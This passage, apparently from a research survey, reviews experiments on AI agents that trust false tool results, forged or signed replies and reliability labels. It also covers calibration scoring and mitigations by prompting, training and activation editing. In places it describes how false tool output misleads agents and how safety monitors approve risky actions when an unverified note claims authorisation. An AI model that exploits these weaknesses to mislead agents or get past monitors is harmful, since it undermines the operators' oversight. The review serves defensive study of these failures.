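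In the last experiment, plain text misled the model in all 60 trials, so the tool format was not necessary. The user had announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and asked the model to inspect both. Because 60 out of 60 is the maximum, the result can't show whether plain text is stronger than a tool result or equal to it. The first experiment and its repeat had seemed to show that tool results carry special authority, but they used a weak comparison, the assistant's earlier message, which had no more effect than giving no code at all.

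This was a small, artificial task. The model had no evidence that the code was false, so it was sensible to give it. The rate at which the model adopted false codes from tool results halved within four days for no known reason, and it also varied by code. In the first experiment, the model adopted SABLE in all eight trials where it was the false code, but AMBER in only two of eight. The results apply to one model and one kind of question.

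The tool result marked "unchecked" was the closest any of these experiments came to a signed reply. It had a field for a content hash but no signature, and the model could not check the hash. The label did not reduce false answers and may have reduced correct ones. When the record was correct, the model gave the right code in 11 of 12 trials with the ordinary version and in 3 of 12 with the "unchecked" version. There were few trials, and Bronder added ten fields and reordered the record at the same time, so the label may not have caused the drop.

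None of the experiments gave an agent the same false reply with and without a valid signature, so they cannot show whether a real signature changes behaviour. The strong effect of the words "verified source" on Kumar and Chopra's models suggests that a label reporting a valid signature could increase adoption. An experiment testing this would also need true replies, to show whether the label helps agents accept them.

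### Checking against another source

Before these experiments, Bronder ran a version of the task with a tool that could look up the true code. Claude Opus 5 used the tool in all 144 trials. The model adopted none of the 96 false codes and gave the right answer in all 48 trials where the record was correct. The lookup was free and always accurate, and the instructions invited the model to use it. The run was also separate and worded differently, so it cannot measure how much the tool reduced errors. It does show that the model would use a reliable check and accept the result when the check was easy to obtain. Checking every time would be wasteful where checks are burdensome, as in the pharmacy after a signed "no".

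Checks are less dependable in practice. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small data tables and altered the tools' replies, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The agents could still inspect the original tables, which remained correct. With a GPT model in three common agent frameworks, success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. When only the first reply was false, running the task again helped considerably, even without an instruction to check. When later replies could also be false, some agents checked and still gave the wrong answer.

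A second model can make the same mistake as the first if it has only the same information. Kaynar and colleagues added a supervising model and a program that compared the agent's answers with the tool's output. The share of wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was incomplete. If the tool returns only half the rows, a total calculated from those rows matches the tool's output, so the comparison does not detect the error.

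Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this problem in a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The tools worked correctly, but the text they displayed left out facts such as a limit on the number of results, so agents told users more than the search supported. In one test, the models that checked the answers accepted incorrect ones 90 times out of 90. When Jeffries added the missing facts to the tool's text, the models rejected the incorrect answers 90 times out of 90. A recall service could make the same change by returning "no recall found among the 50 most recent notices" instead of "no recall found".

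Software can also test a tool before the agent relies on it. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends a tool a set of test questions and blocks the tool if its replies show that it has changed. Impostor tools returned wrong values in 93 of 1,476 calls without the check and in 20 of 1,159 with it, and the number of affected tasks fell from 15 of 16 to nine. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test questions missed what had changed, and those tools passed however many questions they were sent. Testing the recall service on known batches has the same weakness, since an error may affect only other batches.

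## How to measure whether an agent's trust is calibrated

Many of the experiments described so far counted how often a model accepted a false claim, a measure that does not penalise an agent for distrusting everything. Trust is calibrated when an agent relies on a source as much as the source's reliability and the stakes warrant, so a sound test must count the true claims the agent rejects as well as the false claims it accepts.

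A test of calibrated trust needs both true and false claims, from sources whose accuracy the researchers know. It should change one thing at a time and include each question without any claim, to show what the model would have answered anyway. *LaunderBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents notice that many web pages repeat a single source, warns that blanket caution can be mistaken for the ability to tell reliable reports from unreliable ones. An agent that doubted every page would catch all the circular reports but also wrongly doubt all the independent ones.

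### What each score misses

| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | How often the model gives the false content as its answer | Whether the model would have been wrong anyway |
| Override rate | How often false content replaces a correct answer | How sure the model was, and whether the source deserved belief |
| Correlation with reliability | Whether the model moves further for better sources | Whether it moves too far or not far enough |
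| Distance from Bayes' rule | Whether belief moves by the right amount | Whether the model then acts sensibly |
| Cost of decisions | How much the agent's choices lose compared with the best ones | Whether a bad choice came from a wrong belief or a wrong use of it |

The choice of score can change which model looks better. Across the expert, majority, student and AI notes in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked marginally better than GPT-5.4 on adoption rate (20.8% versus 21.4%), but GPT-5.4 looked better on override rate (10.1% versus 14.2%). Ravikiran and Vohra decline to describe a model's response to "correct 90% of the time" as calibration, because judging calibration would require the model's own confidence and a verified record for the source.

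Correlation doesn't measure how much a model changes its estimate. Suppose a model raises its probability of a recall by one percentage point for a poor source, two for a fair one and three for an excellent one. The rank correlation used by Ashkinaze and colleagues would give this model a perfect 1, although the excellent source deserved far more weight. Comparing the model's updates with those given by Bayes' rule would reveal the fault, but that requires the exact likelihood ratio, which researchers usually know only for sources they have invented.

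### Calibration and the Brier score

In forecasting, calibration has the narrower meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. Of the claims an agent calls 80% likely, 80% should be true.

An agent can meet this standard without being much use. Suppose the pharmacy's agent receives 400 signed "yes" replies, of which 100 are true. If it gives every reply a 25% chance of being true, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a true reply from a false one.

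The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better.

| Agent | Stated probability of a recall | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every signature | 100% for all 400 replies | No | 0.75 |
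| Never commits itself | 50% for all 400 | No | 0.25 |
| Knows only the average | 25% for all 400 | Yes | 0.19 |
| Also notices warning signs | 85% for 100 replies, 85 of them true, and 5% for the other 300, 15 of them true | Yes | 0.07 |

A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it really believes. If an agent believes that a claim has probability *q* but states *p*, its expected Brier score is:

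*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on *p*, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the agent cannot gain by exaggerating. It could gain if the score were the plain difference between probability and outcome. With *q* at 25%, it would then expect a score of 0.375 for stating 25% but only 0.25 for stating 0%, so it would do better by claiming certainty that there was no recall.

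The Brier score is a weak guide when the important events are rare. If 1% of batches are under recall, an agent that always states a 0% chance of recall scores 0.01, and one that always states 1% scores 0.0099. The scores are almost identical, but the first agent would never have a reason to check a batch. The score also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although using a recalled batch is much worse than discarding a good one.

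### A four-cell test of signatures

Researchers can measure how a signature affects an agent's trust by varying both whether a reply is authenticated and whether it is true.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | The service correctly reports a recall | The service signs a clerk's error, or an intruder signs a lie |
| No valid signature | Someone pastes a genuine recall notice into an email | An outsider forges a reply |

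Software should check a real signature and pass the result to the model through a channel the sender cannot write to. A forger can type the word "verified" into a prompt as easily as the manufacturer can. Researchers could add that word to some of the unsigned replies to test whether the model relies on the check or the wording. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes a system in which program code appends the trust label, so the label does not depend on what the language model writes.

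The agent also needs evidence besides the signature to tell whether a signed claim is true. This could be a mismatched batch number, an old date or a second source that it can pay to consult.

The number of claims in each cell (signed or unsigned, true or false) matters too. If half the signed claims and half the unsigned ones are true, a signature carries no information about truth within the test, and an agent would be right to ignore it. Cells of equal size are fine for measuring how much a signature changes acceptance, but to judge whether that change is the right size, researchers have to weight the cells by how often each situation occurs in use.

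"No valid signature" can mean that a check failed or that nobody checked, and the difference can be large. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked language models acting as safety monitors to approve or refuse risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. A note said the action was authorised, and Hu varied only what it said about checking that claim. The table shows approval rates for three of the eleven monitors.

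| Monitor | No note | Marked "UNVERIFIED" | No mark | Marked "VERIFIED" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

These monitors treated an unlabelled claim almost exactly like one labelled "verified". Researchers who compared only these two kinds of claim might therefore conclude that labels have no effect, although an explicit warning has a very large one. Some of the other monitors approved most of the actions even with the warning.

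Models can also lose warnings when they summarize. When five models condensed the notes for storage in memory, between 36% and 90% of the summaries, depending on the model, no longer conveyed that the claim was unverified. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data. A thorough test would check whether the status is still there after a model summarizes the claim.

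Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a similar crossed design in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. In 450 tasks, they added a statement that either supported the correct action or competed with it, and labelled its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing only the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. A competing statement labelled untrusted still reduced the models' support for the correct action about half as much as one labelled trusted. Liao and colleagues point out that their label is text standing in for a real provenance channel.

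### Studies with real signatures

Very few studies have used real signatures. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. The publisher of one package falsely claimed in its description that development of the other had stopped. Agents chose the falsely promoted package in all 72 trials without a signature and in 69 of 72 trials with a valid signature from its publisher. In 36 of the 72 signed trials, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature only tied the package to its publisher and had no bearing on whether the rival was still being developed.

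The false claim succeeded every time even without a signature, so this comparison could not have shown that a signature makes it more persuasive. The comparison also covered only false claims, so it does not show whether a signature helps agents accept true ones.

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, tested real signature checks on 926 messages between agents, 712 of them false. The messages reported events such as passed software tests and human approvals. Ghosh also modelled six message and payment protocols already in use, several of which check signatures. The modelled protocols accepted between 504 and all 712 of the false messages. Signatures did not stop these messages because an agent can sign a false message that it wrote itself.

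Ghosh's system instead counts a claim as proven only if a separate service, which the sending agent cannot alter, has recorded the event. It rejected 626 of the false messages, forwarded 76 marked "unproven" and accepted 10. All 10 were out of date. For example, a sender cited tests that the software had passed, but the software had since been changed and then failed them.

Program code gave these verdicts, so the results show what the checks can catch but not how a language model would use them. Hu's monitors suggest that some models would ignore the mark on the 76 "unproven" messages, while others would become too cautious. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) gave language-model agents real signed credentials, but left it to future work to have the model interpret the claims in them. No published study appears to have run all four cells with real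 signature checks and a language model making the decisions.

### How a balanced test can favour the worse policy

Suppose 98% of the verified claims an agent encounters in deployment are true. The agent could accept them all, or it could be more suspicious and reject 60% of the false claims but also 10% of the true ones.

| Share of claims that are false | Errors if the agent accepts everything | Errors under the suspicious policy |
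|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in use | 2% | 10.6% |
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 50% | 25% |

Compared with accepting every claim, the suspicious policy halves the errors in the test but makes more than five times as many in use. Out of 1,000 claims in use, 20 are false, and the suspicious policy catches 12 of them but also rejects 98 true claims. It is better only if accepting a false claim does more than about 8 times (98/12) as much harm as rejecting a true one.

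In general, let π be the share of claims that are false, *d* the share of false claims that the policy rejects and *a* the share of true claims that it rejects. The suspicious policy is better than accepting everything when:

*cost of accepting a falsehood / cost of rejecting a truth* > [(1 − π)/π] × (*a*/*d*)

If the two errors cost the same, the suspicious policy pays off only when more than one verified claim in seven is false.

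The same policy can be sensible for one answer and disastrous for another. In the pharmacy example, using a recalled batch costs 100, discarding a good one costs 10 and a decisive check costs 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that 98% of the service's "no" replies are true and that the same holds for its "yes" replies. The expected losses are then:

| Policy | 1,000 "no" replies | 1,000 "yes" replies |
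|---|---|---|
| Accept every reply | 2,000 | 200 |
| Reject suspicious replies | 1,780 | 9,880 |
| Check suspicious replies | 910 | 190 |

Rejecting a suspicious "no" means discarding a batch that is probably good, but this policy still does slightly better than believing every reply. Rejecting a suspicious "yes" means using a batch that is probably under recall, and the losses are about fifty times those from believing every reply. Checking suspicious replies is best in both cases, so a test that only lets agents accept or reject them omits the best option.

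Hu's results allow a similar calculation for a real model. The "UNVERIFIED" mark cut Llama's approval of risky actions from 60% to 5%, but it also cut approval of safe ones from 70% to 40%. If approving a risky action is as bad as refusing a safe one, the mark helps only when more than about 35% of requests are risky. This estimate is rough because there were only 16 safe requests. Louck and colleagues found a comparable trade-off when they deleted all the publishers' descriptions. No attacks succeeded, but one model changed 12.7% of its choices between honest packages and another changed 21.0%.

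Researchers rarely know what proportion of verified claims are false in practice. They can still report separately how often an agent accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, so that readers can apply their own estimates of that proportion and of the harm each kind of error causes.

### What a reliability label should change

Researchers also disagree about the right behaviour. Ashkinaze and colleagues hold that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. Most of the 299 American language model users they surveyed agreed. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) hold that a reliability label should affect only how confident a fact-checking model is and whether it searches for more evidence. They think the verdict should depend on the content of the evidence.

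Su and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the verdict fixed. First, labels can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might be able to change them. Second, a model's confidence and requests for more evidence can still convey doubt, so a fixed verdict loses no information.

The likelihood-ratio account gives a way to test both positions. Suppose one service reports a recall and another reports none, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If the first service is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, the odds of a recall are 9 × ⅔ = 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If somebody swaps the two labels but leaves the text of the reports unchanged, the odds become 1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6, a probability of 14%. An agent that still concluded there was a recall would be wrong six times out of seven.

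The rule Su and colleagues propose works when all the sources agree, each is right more often than not, and the claim was at least as likely as not beforehand. Suppose a single source reports a recall that had a 50% probability beforehand. Lowering the source's accuracy from 90% to 60% lowers the probability of a recall from 90% to 60%, so the confidence changes but the verdict doesn't. If the probability was 30% beforehand, the same change lowers it from 79% to 39%, and the verdict should change too because it is now more likely wrong than right.

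Part of the disagreement is about which question the model is answering. If the question is whether a text supports a claim, the publisher's reputation is irrelevant. The fact-checking task used by Su and colleagues, with its verdicts of "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", is closer to this kind of question. The pharmacy's agent needs to know whether the manufacturer has actually recalled the batch, so its answer should take the source's reliability into account.

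Because labels may be false, an agent should give them less weight, but it should not ignore them. If there is a 20% chance that a source labelled 90% accurate is really 60% accurate, its expected accuracy is 84%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 5.25, which is still considerable. Labels that an attacker could easily change would deserve much less weight, which is another reason to supply labels from outside the text.

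Su and colleagues accept that a system with only unreliable sources could reasonably abstain. The pharmacy cost calculations support that weaker rule, since checking was the cheapest choice over a wide range of probabilities.

The principle that Ashkinaze and colleagues defend fits the likelihood-ratio account better, although a model that is already almost certain should barely change its confidence when any source agrees with it. They also hold that a model with a correct answer should keep it when a source contradicts it. But deferring to a source that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable, as with Ravikiran and Vohra's experts. For example, a model that is 60% sure the answer is "yes" should lower that to 14% when a source with 90% accuracy says "no".

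### A benchmark with known best decisions

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, score a model's decisions by their expected cost. In each of their 324 scenarios, published in October, the model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or pay for a backup. The prompt gives every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang can calculate the best action at each step.

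In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to good or weak with equal probability. Failure on the last job costs 12, and a backup that guarantees success costs 3.5. If the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the calculation for the last one is:

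1. The success raises the probability that the partner is good at X from 70% to 87.5%.
2. The software change lowers it to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%.
3. The chance of success on the last job is then 73.5%, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 26.5% = 3.18.

Delegating costs less than using the backup. If the partner had failed the first job, delegating the last one would cost 5.88, which is more than the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect the decision, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

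The share of scenarios in which a model made all three decisions correctly ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Qwen's failures were replies with unreadable formatting, which ended the scenario and counted as errors.

Many models bought tests that were not worth the price. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could test one of two partners before starting work, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Together, the seven models bought 108 needless tests in 224 opportunities, or nearly half the time. In 61 of those cases, the result could not have lowered later costs at all. In another scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped tests worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5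 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was best.

A model can respond to evidence in the right direction and still act wrongly. Chu and Huang gave models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in the rules behind it. Sonnet changed or kept its decision as it should have in all 36 pairs, but both of its decisions were correct in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and a performance contract after the partner failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after success and an unnecessary guaranteed contract after failure. This mistake would not show up in a correlation between trust and evidence.

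In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, but this did not reliably fix their decisions either. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but got three decisions wrong that it had got right before. A test that scored only stated probabilities would therefore miss some of the decision errors that matter to a pharmacy.

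Chu and Huang ran each scenario once per model, so they did not measure how much a model's choices vary between runs. None of the scenarios tests a signature, and the models did not have to start by estimating how reliable a partner was likely to be. The pharmacy's agent would have to make that estimate before it could do a calculation like the one above.

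## Experiments on instructing and training models to weigh sources

Researchers have tried to stop models from accepting false reports by instructing the models, labelling the reports, training the models further and changing their internal activations. Several of these experiments tested only false reports, so they cannot show whether the methods also make models trust true reports less.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

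Yang and colleagues gave six of their models one of three extra instructions:

- **Compare:** Before answering, compare the tool's result with what you already know and with the constraints of the task.
- **Verify:** If the result conflicts with what you know, make one further check of a different kind. For a search, this meant a new query aimed at a different source. For a calculation, it meant working out the answer another way.
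- **Disclose:** If the evidence conflicts, tell the user what the competing claims are and what each is based on.

The table shows accuracy when the tool was correct and the adoption rate when it was false, as percentages averaged over the six models.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search: adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
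| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code: adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

The "Compare" instruction reduced adoption the most for searches and sub-agents, but it also made agents less accurate when those tools were right. For searches, nearly all of that loss came from one model, Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with false results, it received the false answer 49% of the time, compared with 90% without the instruction, so it had probably stopped searching for many questions. It could answer only 42% of the questions without searching, so skipping about two searches in five would explain the drop in accuracy. Similarly, an agent that stops checking the recall service will miss true recalls as well as false ones.

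On search questions where the agents saw the false answer both with and without the instruction, "Compare" cut adoption of that answer by 5.3 percentage points and "Verify" cut it by 4.0. When the search results were correct, "Compare" lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while "Verify" barely lowered it. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, "Compare" reduces total errors only when more than about 38% of search results are false (3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3)). "Verify" would reduce them at almost any rate of false results, though the extra searches take time.

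These averages combine very different results from individual models. With the code executor, "Verify" cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma 4 31B's at about 20%. With the sub-agent, it raised Qwen's from 42.2% to 49.1%.

Verification can probably achieve more than this experiment showed, because the agents had no correct source to consult. Further searches returned the same false answer, the sub-agent repeated the same summary, and the code executor altered every number it printed. The agents could rely only on memory and arithmetic. In Bronder's experiment, Claude Opus 5 could look up the true code and adopted none of the false ones.

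"Compare" helped most with facts that never change, where memory deserves the most weight. It reduced adoption of false search answers from 72.6% to 60.0% for these facts, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for fast-changing ones.

The adoption rate is a poor measure of "Disclose" because an agent that gave the false search answer with a clear warning still counted as adopting it, although the instruction was to give such a warning.

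### Why another request to check had no effect

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each tool result. This did not change how often agents treated a reply as a problem. That seems to contradict the result for "Verify", but the two experiments differed in several ways.

Kraishan's instruction was a general request to check, while "Verify" specified when the agent should act (if the result conflicts with its knowledge) and what it should do next (make a different kind of query or calculation).

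The agents also differed in what they could check from their own knowledge. Yang and colleagues used general facts and arithmetic, which a model can often recall or work out. Kraishan's tools reported on simulated files, bookings and trading accounts. If an account balance is wrong by 40%, a model that has never seen the account has little reason to doubt it. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which a short disclaimer did help models detect errors, including a faulty calculator's. The pharmacy's agent is more like Kraishan's agents, because it has no memory of whether batch 4417 is under recall. Instructing it to compare the reply with its own knowledge would help little, so it would need a second source.

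The two studies also measured success differently. Kraishan looked at whether the agent's next message treated the reply as a problem, while Yang and colleagues looked at the final answer. An agent that checked a result and corrected it without saying so would have failed Kraishan's test but passed Yang's.

Finally, Kraishan tried the line on only one pair of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. The pair received fewer than 100 silently wrong replies in each condition, with the line and without it. By a rough calculation, chance could produce a difference of about 14 points either way. The effects of "Verify" averaged between 4 and 10 points, so Kraishan's experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

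### Asking the model to rate the source first

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four instructions for the model in their experiment with news sites. One was to reason step by step, and another was to rate the site's reliability before updating its answer. A third described the update as an optimal combination of old and new evidence, weighted by the site's reliability. The last was to decide first whether its original answer had been correct.

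They report that simple instructions, such as to rate the site first, improved different aspects of the models' use of evidence. This is more encouraging than a lower adoption rate would be, because the sites gave true figures as well as false ones, so a model could not do well on their main measures just by distrusting every site.

But an instruction like this can only prompt a model to use the judgement it already has, and the models' ratings agreed only moderately with the experts'. A model that wrongly rates a site as reliable may follow that site more closely after being asked to think about reliability.

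### Labels attached to search results

The operator of a search tool could attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a label to every false search result and telling the six models to consider the label.

| Label on the results | Adoption of the false answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
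| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |

The agents adopted a false answer from Reddit as often as one from Reuters. They adopted 71.5% of the false answers labeled with a reliability of 0.10. The labels "High" and "Low" made the clearest difference, 4.4 points when compared on the same questions. None of the labels had a clear effect when the agents were not instructed to consider them.

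The gap between "High" and "Low" matters more than the drop from 75.4% to 70.3%, since a good label should raise trust in some results and lower it in others. But Yang and colleagues labelled only false results, so we don't know whether "Low" would also lead agents to reject true ones. All the results for a question also carried the same label, so agents could never choose a result with a higher label over one with a lower label. A label could have a larger effect when two sources disagree.

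### The label-swap test

Su and colleagues tested whether changing the labels alone would change a fact-checking model's verdict. Their test works as follows:

1. The model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence. Each piece has a text, the web domain it came from and a trust label (high, medium, low or unknown).
2. The model says whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. It also states its confidence and whether it needs more evidence.
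3. The researchers change every "high" label to "low" and every "low" label to "high". The texts and domains stay the same.
4. The model answers again.
5. The researchers count how often the verdict changed, using only cases where the model's confidence was at least 70% before or after the swap.

The test used 1,584 claims from three collections, with two versions of the prompt. When the swap lowered the labels, the models became less confident and asked for more evidence, and when it raised them, the reverse happened. This held in 49 of 50 comparisons for confidence and 49 of 50 for requests for evidence.

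The swap also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, depending on the model, the claims and the prompt. It changed 16% to 50% of the confident verdicts of Veri-R1, a model that other researchers had trained to verify claims.

One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's own website, 5,396 and 5,872. With "high" labels, a Qwen3 model classified the claim as supported, with 95% confidence. With "low" labels, it returned a verdict of not enough information and a request for more.

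Su and colleagues count every changed verdict as an error, but some of the changes were reasonable on the likelihood-ratio account. In their main test, which used real-world claims and a neutral prompt, 78% of the changes by a trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were to or from "not enough information". A cautious agent might well abstain when every source has a low rating.

Switches between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to defend. For this model, 74% of them involved evidence with no "low" labels before the swap, so the swap lowered every "high" label. Lowering the labels is a reason to be less sure of a verdict, but not to become confident of the opposite one.

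Stating the rule in the prompt made the verdicts less stable. Su and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told the models to base the verdict on the evidence and use the labels only to set their confidence and guide further searching. The share of verdicts that changed rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0% on the real-world claims.

The likely reason is that the same prompt also included an instruction to request more evidence, and not commit to a verdict, when only low-trust sources were available. Nearly all the changes were to or from "not enough information". The prompt also reduced the model's accuracy with the original labels from 61.7% to 57.1%.

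### Training on both versions of the labels

Su and colleagues first trained the Qwen3 models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Each model wrote eight answers to each claim, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Answers earned rewards for giving the correct verdict, using the right format and citing suitable evidence, but no reward was based on labels.

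This made the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to labels in all six combinations of claims and prompt. In the main test, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. The 4-billion-parameter model showed small changes in both directions.

The training data may have contributed. Every claim with a low-trust source was false, so a model could earn rewards by associating "low" with "refutes". But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model switched between "supports" and "refutes" less often after training. The overall increase in switches came from switches to and from "not enough information". The model abstained more often in general, giving that verdict for 26% of claims instead of 16%.

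To reduce the effect, Su and colleagues changed the training as follows:

1. They included each claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped.
2. They kept the same correct verdict for both versions.
3. The model wrote eight answers to each version, and training compared each answer only with the others for the same version.
4. They left the rewards as they were, so the model's confidence and requests for evidence could still respond to the labels.

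A model trained this way gains nothing by basing its verdict on the labels. The table shows the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's confident verdicts that changed with the labels.

| Claims and prompt | Ordinary training | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world claims, neutral prompt | 8.9% | −1.1 | −13% |
| Real-world claims, rule stated | 20.0% | −1.5 | −7% |
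| Claims with conflicting sources, neutral prompt | 4.4% | −1.5 | −35% |
| Claims with conflicting sources, rule stated | 8.2% | −1.7 | −20% |
| Scientific claims, neutral prompt | 3.8% | −0.6 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Scientific claims, rule stated | 10.1% | +0.4 | Not distinguishable from zero |

The method did not make the model more likely to discount good evidence. Its accuracy with the original labels was the same or slightly higher in all six cases, and in the main test its confidence still responded to the labels. The method also helped when the researchers removed the labels, a change that was not part of the model's training.

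The improvement was small, though, preventing about one changed verdict for every 90 confident ones in the main test. A label was less likely to make the model abstain, but the model switched between "supports" and "refutes" as often as before. Most of the claims whose verdicts had changed in nearly every run after ordinary training still had their verdicts change in every run.

At 8 billion parameters, the method had no detectable effect. The share of changed verdicts was 14.7%, compared with 15.0% after ordinary training, and the true difference could be from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 1.3. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned too little from the extra examples because they had to use a learning rate four times smaller to keep its training stable, but they have not tested this explanation.

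### Training agents to resist false search results

Yang and colleagues tried four common training methods on three models, using search results that were sometimes false. In the first, the model imitated 194 successful runs with correct search results. The second added 64 runs in which an agent had resisted a false result. In the third, the model learned from 327 pairs of responses to prefer resisting a false result over adopting it. The fourth rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were true or false.

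Each cell gives the change in accuracy with correct results, followed by the change in adoption of false ones, in percentage points.

| Training method | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful runs | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Imitation with examples of resistance | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preferring resistance | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
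| Rewarding correct answers | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Adoption fell by more than chance would easily explain in only three of the twelve trained models, two of which were versions of Qwen. The third was the Gemma model trained to imitate successful runs, and its accuracy with correct results fell by more than its resistance rose. Training models to prefer resistance was the only method that reduced adoption in all three starting models without a large loss of accuracy, but two of the reductions were tiny.

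All the runs that the models learned to imitate came from Qwen, which may be why imitation harmed the other two models more. The training sets were small, so larger ones could give better results.

In another experiment, Gemma 4 12B was trained to imitate a teacher model's answers to a mixture of true and false search results. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, depending on the mixture, and its adoption of false results rose slightly. The trained versions received the false answer in 91 to 180 of the 418 test runs, compared with 359 before training. As with Qwen under the "Compare" instruction, they may have searched less often.

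Training seems to work much better for explicit errors than for plausible false answers, which come with no error message that an agent could learn to respond to. Kraishan cites an earlier system, PALADIN, that trained agents on examples of failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%.

### Training on a source's record

The label-swap method teaches a model that labels are irrelevant to the right verdict, because each claim keeps its verdict when the labels change. The pharmacy's agent instead needs to learn to give more weight to reports from more accurate sources.

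Examples for that kind of training could show the source's past answers and which were right. Models can already use such a record to some extent, as they did with Guan's river forecasters.

The choice of reward would affect whether a model learns to distinguish between sources. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the model has only one source's answer to a yes-or-no question. If it is rewarded only for correct answers, its best policy is to follow whichever source it has, so the reward does not train it to distinguish between them. If the reward is based on the Brier score, its best policy is to assign 90% confidence to the first source's answer and 60% to the second's. The training examples would also need the right mix of true and false reports, since a model that saw mostly false ones would learn to distrust good sources.

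### Removing the "authority" direction

Kumar and Chopra tried to reduce models' deference to sources by editing their activations. They measured how the activations changed when a "verified source" endorsed an answer, averaging over correct and wrong endorsements. They called this average change the authority direction and removed it while the models answered. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer that the source endorsed.

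| Model | Trivia: before | Trivia: after | Everyday physical reasoning: before | Everyday physical reasoning: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42.7% | 5.2% | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59.9% | 44.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% |
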